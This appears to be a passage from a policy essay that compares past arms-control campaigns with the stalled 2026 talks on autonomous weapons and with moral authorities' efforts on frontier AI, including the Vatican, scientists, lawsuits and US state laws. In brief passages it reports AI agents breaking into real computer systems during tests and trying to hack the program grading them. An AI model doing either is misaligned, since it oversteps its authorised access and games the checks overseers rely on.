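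Researchers have also paid more attention to successes. Bennett chose his ten treaties partly for their many ratifications, good compliance and reduction of harm, so he could learn more about how successful treaties come about than about why others fail. Scharre and Lamberth's history is more useful here because it includes failed attempts. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities. The harm was visible and violations were obvious, but armed forces found the weapons too useful and the rules too hard to follow in war.

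Scharre and Lamberth conclude from such failures that complete bans work better than rules about when an army may use a weapon. They call the CCW's rules on mines and incendiary weapons "a miserable failure". But states have mostly accepted complete bans on weapons they could spare, so it is hard to tell whether these bans succeeded because the rules were clear or because the weapons had little military value. Scharre and Lamberth also suggest that a total ban on military aircraft or submarines might have succeeded, which is hard to believe given how much weight they put on military value.

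Other conditions in the table are hard to separate in the same way. Retired generals are more likely to sign a letter against a weapon they never much needed, so low military value may produce some of the pressure inside the states that hold it. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each case ended, and may score a doubtful condition more generously if the case was a success.

The conditions also explain timing poorly. Atmospheric tests were as easy to define, detect and replace in 1959 as in 1963, but Khrushchev accepted a ban on them only after the missile crisis. Bennett found that most treaties take decades to make and depend on favourable political circumstances, which supporters can prepare for but seldom create.

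Changes within a single case give better evidence than the table, because many things stay the same. The Pentagon cancelled the American rifle-mounted laser five weeks after the Army ordered it. The weapon had not become less useful in that time, so military value cannot explain the cancellation. Military value also cannot easily explain why Latvia's government left the mine ban the year after its own armed forces advised staying.

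## The attempt to repeat the method with autonomous weapons

Many of the organisations that helped to ban landmines and cluster munitions have also spent more than a decade seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have the support of friendly governments and a large majority of states, but in November 2026 they could not get the members of the CCW even to open negotiations.

### From a ban to a two-part proposal

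Human Rights Watch and several other groups founded Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly the following April. CCW members held three informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit campaigners with getting the subject into the UN's arms control talks.

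The campaign originally wanted a complete ban, but in 2021 the ICRC proposed a narrower one. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and explain, and any that armies design or use to attack people. Armies could use the rest only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, for a limited time, over a limited area, and where no civilians were present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

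Under this proposal, a gun that fires at anyone who crosses a border would be illegal, but a warship could keep an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. An army could send a drone to look for tanks in an empty desert but not in a town. Like the laser protocol, the proposal would ban a use that people find abhorrent and allow uses that armies want to keep. That distinction is harder to maintain with autonomous weapons, because a programmer could switch the same drone from hunting vehicles to hunting soldiers.

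In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Negotiations had still not begun in August 2026, when they appealed again and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) describes a forum in New York that September whose sponsors included six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Pope Leo XIV made his own appeal in October.

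Moral authorities have rarely been so united about a weapon. But Guterres and Spoljaric set a much weaker deadline than Lloyd Axworthy did for the landmine ban. They had no conference of their own to offer, so a government could let the date pass without refusing anything.

### What Rosert and Sauer thought was wrong

Rosert and Sauer had predicted trouble in 2020. They compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines, and concluded that it had copied them too closely.

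The campaign's main argument was that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate because machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. Campaigners had won against mines and cluster munitions by arguing that those weapons were indiscriminate, but Rosert and Sauer thought it much less clear that autonomous weapons would break the laws of war. The argument also weakens as the software improves. Campaigners have no data comparable to the dud counts from Lebanon on how often an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier.

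Autonomy is also abstract. Blinding lasers were just as unfamiliar in the 1980s, but anyone could imagine going blind.

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes:

- argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is;
- ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons;
- stay in the CCW, but challenge its tradition of consensus and press for majority votes.

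The argument from dignity still holds if the software improves. But a sceptic can still ask why a precise algorithm offends a soldier's dignity more than a shell that a gunner fires from 30 kilometres away without knowing whom it will hit. A duty of human control requires negotiators to define control instead of a class of weapons. The expert group was still debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

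Campaigners have since moved towards Rosert and Sauer's advice on dignity and control. On its website, Stop Killer Robots calls for new law to ensure "human control over force" and gives prominence to "digital dehumanisation", the idea that technology reduces the value of human beings. It still demands a ban on systems that target people. Rosert and Sauer may not have caused the change, since the ICRC was moving in a similar direction.

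The advice about voting got nowhere. A state that benefits from a veto can also object to giving it up.

### The week in Geneva

The CCW was barely functioning by the time its members had to decide. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory committee that the group did adopt a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls that report heavily watered down.

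Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the experts' draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 that belonged to the CCW. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) had presented the November 2026 review conference as the moment to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

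The conference opened on Monday 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). The same day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Diplomats had expected this. The day before, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had described the dispute as mainly about whether and when the European Union could speak. The ICRC is also an observer, so a strict rule could have silenced the most expert organisation at the conference.

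Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within one year. Løvold followed what happened to the wording after that:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
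| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

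The majority had already given up the guarantee of a binding treaty by two in the morning. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The talks ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report.

### Who objected, and why

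Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names both the United States and Russia. Løvold, who wants a treaty, blames both in his headline and describes both weakening the text over the week, but in his account of the last hours only Russia refuses. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The decisive bargaining took place behind closed doors, so no public record exists to confirm such details. The United States clearly opposed a binding mandate, but nobody has shown that it would have blocked the two o'clock text alone.

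The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real systems would count. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

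Most governments replied that nobody wrote the existing law with automated targeting in mind. Russia is right that commanders must direct attacks only at military targets, whatever weapon they use. But the law does not specify how well a commander must understand what a machine will attack an hour after launch, and a treaty could set that standard. Governments banned blinding lasers without settling whether older law already prohibited them.

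### An "empty agreement" or a "step forward"?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

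The earlier mandates help to decide between them. In 2021 CCW members told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Swiss are partly right, because the 2026 mandate asks for an instrument rather than just a set of elements. But it returns to the 2021 verb, "elaborate", and governments are no closer to agreeing that the result should bind them.

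Campaigners probably overestimate how much losing the word "negotiate" matters. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later states adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start. The experts on autonomous weapons will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft provisions and will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Both the recommendation and any protocol will be open to a veto.

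Stop Killer Robots announced halfway through the conference that 98 states supported a binding instrument, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating it. The total may also include a few states outside the CCW, as the August count did. Even so, two-thirds of the convention's 128 members is 86, so the majority would very probably have won under the two-thirds voting rule used at the Oslo landmine conference.

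### The conditions that failed

The veto let Russia and the United States block a mandate, and they wanted to use it because of the weapons' military value. This is the main difference from the earlier campaigns. Armies were losing interest in many of their mines in the 1990s, but they are becoming more interested in autonomy because of what they see in current wars, above all in Ukraine.

Both sides there jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that loses its link on the final approach usually misses, so engineers have added software that keeps it on course to a target the pilot has already chosen. Because a person selected the target, that drone is not yet an autonomous weapon. The next step is to let the software find a target when the link fails earlier. This solves the same problem, and each side expects the other to do it. Armies have a partial substitute in drones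 that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cable limits how far they can fly.

Some campaigners have made this problem worse. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute described autonomous weapons as "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms". A general who believed this would want the weapons. In the landmine campaign, by contrast, the ICRC had commissioned a soldier to show that mines seldom made a military difference.

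Several other conditions are also weak. The harm is hard to show, because a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that the technology was already on the battlefield, but a reporter at the scene of a strike can rarely find out whether a soldier or a program chose the victim. Inspectors would have the same difficulty, since two drones with the same hardware may run different software, which an army could change overnight.

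The definition is also a problem. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally uses the usual broad definition, which covers a ship's anti-missile gun as well as a drone that hunts infantry. Unlike "anti-personnel mine", this definition doesn't identify which weapons to ban, so most of the argument is about the restrictions.

There is also little sign that voters, legislators or senior officers in Russia or the United States are pressing their governments in the way that led the Pentagon to cancel its blinding laser or Britain to give up its cluster munitions.

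Rosert and Sauer were right to doubt that the campaign would get a treaty from the CCW. But campaigners adopted much of their advice on what to argue and ask for, and still failed. Better arguments may have helped win over more governments, but the campaign did not lack friendly governments in November 2026.

### What a treaty outside the CCW could do

Løvold concludes that states which want rules must now look elsewhere. One alternative is the General Assembly, where 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution that opened consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The seven governments that pushed for a one-year deadline include several obvious sponsors, among them Austria, which drafted the landmine ban. If one of them convened a conference with majority voting, the conference could probably produce a treaty within a few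 years.

Such a treaty could bar the armies of most countries from having weapons that target people, and it could restrict exports if some manufacturing countries joined. It would give parliaments and investors in countries that did not join a standard to cite. Its direct benefit would be greatest in civil wars, where a government's promise protects its own citizens.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would do less between states than the mine ban, because a country that gives up autonomous drones is no safer from a neighbour that keeps them. Ukraine would have little reason to join while it is fighting Russia, and the five states that left the mine ban because of Russia are unlikely to accept a new restriction that Russia rejects. American allies would probably ask for a clause on joint operations like the one in the cluster munition treaty.

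A rival process might also put pressure on the experts who meet in 2027 and 2028. Norway's talks on cluster munitions put similar pressure on CCW members, who still gave up in 2011 without agreeing on a protocol.

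## What moral authorities have achieved on frontier AI so far

The campaign against autonomous weapons could concentrate on governments, because they decide which weapons their armies use. Frontier AI comes mainly from a few companies, so churches, scientists and campaigners have had to address those companies as well as the governments that could regulate them. The five levels of influence still apply, with small changes. Changes in companies' declared positions also count, as do national and state laws as well as treaties, and "conduct" includes a developer delaying, limiting or abandoning a model.

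By early December 2026 these actors had helped put the dangers of AI on many governments' agendas and had influenced the wording of a few laws. Nobody has shown that they made a frontier company give up a model it wanted to build.

### The Vatican's first approaches

The Vatican started with a pledge for companies, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Its bioethics body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, signed the pledge on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. Signatories endorse principles such as accountability, impartiality and privacy. Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce joined later. In July 2024, Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders signed in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park, accompanied by Christians, Jews and Muslims (Holy See Press Office, 2024).

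At most, the pledge changed its signatories' stated positions. It is voluntary, and Microsoft and IBM had already published similar principles of their own in 2018, so they gave up little by signing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies that now build the strongest models, are not among the major signatories that Love lists.

Two Vatican departments set out a fuller position in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), which Pope Francis approved. They wanted a human being to bear final responsibility for any decision involving AI, and they worried about how much power a few companies held. They thought the "existential risk" that some researchers feared deserved serious attention, but considered misuse by malicious people more pressing. There is no sign that any government acted on the document, though it prepared the Church for a stronger one.

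### What Leo XIV means by "disarming" AI

Pope Leo XIV released the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 25 May 2026. An encyclical ranks well above the American bishops' 1983 letter on deterrence. Unusually for a pope, Leo launched it himself. In his address, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), he said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and that he had chosen that strong word to attract attention. He compared AI to nuclear energy, as another great technical power that needs public control.

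By disarming AI, Leo means much more than keeping it out of weapons. In passages that Love quotes, he wants to free AI from a mentality of "armed" competition, in which companies and countries race to dominate through more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He denies that being able to build such systems gives anyone a right to govern others. He does not reject the technology, but he thinks regulation is not enough, because AI must also be free of monopolies and open to public debate.

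In the encyclical and in later remarks, he has asked governments to:

- regulate AI robustly and slow its development;
- make sure that people remain responsible for military decisions and in control of the use of force;
- agree on an international framework to restrain the AI arms race;
- create institutions with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people whom AI harms;
- share the benefits of AI with poorer people and countries.

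The 1983 bishops opposed specific policies, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, so anyone could tell whether Washington had complied. Leo's demands are broader, and a government could claim to meet most of them without stopping any particular model. They may also conflict with one another. He wants everyone to have access to the patents, data and infrastructure behind AI, which would weaken the large companies but also increase the number of developers who would have to agree to a slowdown.

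### An AI company at the launch

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. Fortune (2026) explains the invitation as part of the Vatican's decade-long effort to talk with Silicon Valley. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* traces that effort to private meetings called the Minerva Dialogues. Olah admitted that commercial and geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition can push a frontier company away from doing the right thing. He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah, 2026).

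This was a striking admission for an executive, but Olah did not promise that Anthropic would build anything differently. The company also stood to gain from appearing beside the pope, since it was in a legal battle with the Trump administration over access to its technology. The Catholic writer Matthew Walther, who calls AI "unambiguously evil", questioned how the invitation looked, according to *The Grand Humbling* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that strongly supports the pope. Olah may well have meant what he said, but outsiders cannot tell how much his company's interests influenced it.

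The Church may have had more influence on how Anthropic's models behave. Love reports that Olah regularly consults Catholic thinkers about the ethics of the company's model, Claude. Even if their advice has changed Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has continued to build more powerful versions.

Leo and Olah also disagreed about what these models are. Leo wrote that they feel neither joy nor pain. Olah told the same audience that his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant. The disagreement matters legally because Leo opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He fears that someone harmed by an AI system would then have to confront "a faceless entity", and that the people responsible could escape blame.

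### Dismissal in Washington and Silicon Valley

The Trump administration's response to the encyclical was mixed. Vice President JD Vance called it "very profound", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that governments with sweeping power over AI would use it to censor and watch their citizens. Leo later called for independent oversight under which people could challenge decisions about AI. This proposal partly answers Sacks's concern, but it depends on institutions that do not yet exist.

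Trump himself was blunter, calling concerns about AI safety a "HOAX" and a "SICK conspiracy" in September. A White House official told Lotz (2026, *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims after Trump calls fears a "hoax"*) that Trump meant the Democrats' use of the issue before the midterm elections. On a flight home from France on 28 September, a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks. Leo replied that he was not in "panic mode" but that the experts' concerns were not "fake news". He also criticised Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for opposing limits and government regulation.

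Only days earlier, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). Leo's remarks on the plane came too late to have influenced the agreement. The encyclical came early enough, but an arrangement limited to national security incidents fits the two governments' interests better than it fits Leo's programme. Trump depends more on the votes of American evangelicals, but they had no visible success either. Two of their leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him in May 2025 to warn against building autonomous machines smarter than people.

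Most people in Silicon Valley said nothing about Pope Leo's encyclical. Metz (2026) interviewed Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher who co-founded a communal house for AI developers in San Francisco, for *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*. Nixon thought that people there had noticed the encyclical's launch only because Olah spoke, and that the Church could have no position on AI because it did not understand it. The headline of LA Catholics' *Silicon Valley's reaction to pope's encyclical* (2026) included the words "I don't think it's on their radar".

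Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan, made a more interesting criticism. He thought Leo had avoided the hardest question, where people will find meaning once machines think better than they do, and had taken up the "awkward role" of an advocate for European-style regulation. Ball has a point that the Church's authority is strongest on questions of meaning. But if Leo had left regulation alone, governments would have had even less to act on.

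### The Vatican's meetings with scientists

Leo had said at the launch that the Church had no technical answers, and the Vatican soon invited people who might have some. From 14 to 16 July 2026 it hosted more than 200 Nobel laureates and other scholars at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, for an assembly on AI and nuclear war (Adibuah, 2026, *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*). The assembly ended with a declaration, signed in Rome, that called on leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that the participants also urged the public to mobilise before people lose control.

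A smaller meeting followed at the Vatican on 30 October, organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life with Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) lists Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the speakers at a private session beforehand. Besides making his appeal on autonomous weapons, Leo told participants that people already knew many of the right principles and that the "most urgent" need was for international institutions to apply them, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

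The meetings gave scientists a moral platform and the Church technical advice, much as the Holy See's academy of sciences has long done. They also brought the Church closer to one side of the debate over AI, since the Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. No government is known to have changed its policy because of either meeting.

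### Scientists' statements and resignations

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviors of AI. Candidates included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing a system to copy itself without human approval. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

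A month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed it, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI. No major government has adopted the prohibition, and the leading companies have kept releasing stronger models. Both statements reached the agenda level, though other scientists and officials had been warning of the same dangers since at least 2023.

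Resignations had a more immediate effect on the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

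Huang had attributed some of the alarm to people spreading fear for profit, but it is hard to accuse someone who gives up a well-paid job of that. Coxon's resignation, however, came just as Anthropic was disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic first reported three incidents on 30 July and had reported a fourth by 9 September. The public therefore had two reasons to worry at once, and no survey can show how much each contributed.

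On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio urged other safety-minded employees to leave too. The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence for and against his advice. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944 without delaying it, but he later led the Pugwash conferences and shared a Nobel Peace Prize with them. Hans Bethe kept working with the government after the war, and his panel gave Eisenhower the technical grounds to stop testing in 1958. Employees who leave can speak more freely and deprive the company of skilled work, but they give up the chance to find a dangerous flaw before release. It is not known how many people have taken Bengio's advice, or whether any company has changed a project because of it.

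### Campaigners and the November lawsuit

Unlike the landmine coalition, AI campaigners don't share a single demand. PauseAI wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. ControlAI lobbies legislators, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That is a real change in declared positions, but Britain has not passed such a law.

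American campaigners have public opinion largely on their side. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast. AI incidents, job losses and disputes over data centres give people plenty of reasons to think so without any campaign.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which legislators had not done. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity.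 The lawsuit applies accountability politics to companies instead of governments.

Unlike a pope or a petition, a court could compel the companies to stop, but the campaigners have a difficult legal case to make. Under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its resources to counter a harmful practice, which may help the campaigners. They would still have to persuade the judge that a general danger to humanity is an unfair business practice. The suit is three weeks old and has not yet restrained anyone.

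### How far the ICRC's work reaches

The ICRC has stayed close to its mandate. Its work on AI extends well beyond autonomous weapons but nearly always concerns war and its victims. Its position paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019) covers weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, and the use of AI to advise commanders on matters such as whom to attack or detain. In 2024 the ICRC also adopted rules for its own use of AI in relief work.

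The Red Cross has not led any campaign to limit the training of general-purpose models. This is understandable, because its field hospitals are not treating large numbers of people injured by chatbots, and governments that trust it as a neutral guardian of the laws of war might resent its advice on industrial policy. Without it, campaigners lack the organisation that did most to make the medical case against blinding lasers.

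### What governments have done, and why

The details below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) and Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

| Response | Date | Content |
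|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
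| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Guterres's appeal | 23 November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General asks countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year |

The state laws are the best evidence that experts influenced binding rules. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio had supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which broadly followed their recommendations. The campaign group Encode co-sponsored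 SB 53.

Industry interests also explain much of the difference between the two bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required what they were already doing. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York also had the RAISE Act brought closer to California's law before she approved it. The experts and campaigners helped make a voluntary practice a legal requirement, but they did not get the liability that the companies had resisted.

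Newsom signed the California law in September 2025, before *Magnifica Humanitas* and the 2026 break-ins, so neither can have produced it. The Illinois law is harder to judge because the governor signed it in July 2026, two months after the encyclical, though Anthropic did not disclose its first break-ins until the end of that month. These laws have already survived some pressure. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules, and Illinois still passed its law.

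The Paris Call is more likely a response to the incidents that companies had been disclosing since July, because it promises shared alerts, which address that problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing did not require them to stop anything. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The incidents are more directly connected to the European Commission's plan to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters reported on 4 December. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

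Guterres's appeal closely resembles what Leo had asked for 24 days earlier, but the timing is weak evidence that Leo influenced him. Guterres had been calling for international oversight of AI since 2023, before Leo became pope, and in 2026 he could also cite the break-ins. Historians can trace the Dutch missile delay through cabinet records, and they know from Wiesner what Kennedy asked about fallout. No comparable records are public yet for the decisions of 2026. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

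## Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

The American and Chinese governments both count as holders of frontier AI here. Private companies own the models, but the strongest come from the United States and their main challengers from China, and either government could stop the companies on its territory. On that reading, frontier AI fully meets only one of the eight conditions, a forum without a veto, and such a forum does little good if the holders stay away.

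### Harm with few victims to show

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was most alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the attacks hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

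That is a forecast, so newspapers have nothing to photograph. The break-ins of 2026 are the closest thing AI has to strontium in baby teeth, because they prove that a danger exists without identifying anyone it has injured. But they are harder to understand than a radioactive tooth, which alarmed parents at once, because few people can read a server log.

AI has visible victims. American families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in ChatGPT. Such cases naturally lead to rules on how chatbots treat vulnerable users, like those California passed in 2025. But a company could obey those rules and still build a superintelligence. The condition therefore holds only partly, because the harm people can see and the harm campaigners most fear require different laws.

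### Naming a capability or counting operations

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) judged broad bans on AI unlikely to succeed, partly because it is hard to draw clear lines between acceptable and unacceptable uses. A narrower rule could forbid a specific capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, or limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

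A ban on a capability targets what people actually fear, but nobody can test for the capability until the model exists, and the test may miss it. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) points out that some models keep improving as users apply more compute to a task, far beyond the most the models used per task in training. A laboratory that tests with little compute may therefore clear a model that a user with more compute can make dangerous.

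A compute limit avoids this problem because a developer can calculate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. California's SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that set performance records. The threshold would therefore miss several of the most capable models, which lawmakers meant it to cover.

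Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect by training small models with the public methods and datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute for the same result. A limit of 10^26 operations set in 2019 would have needed to fall to about 2 × 10^24 by 2025 to exclude equally capable models. Large models may have improved at a different rate, but any fixed limit becomes looser as training becomes more efficient.

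OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. As Kaplan (2026) recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Better algorithms do not loosen a limit on loss, because loss measures the result of training.

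However, loss does not measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, 149 against 137. The comparison is rough because companies used different data and settings for these measurements. Still, a company that reached a loss limit could do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring its own safety risks.

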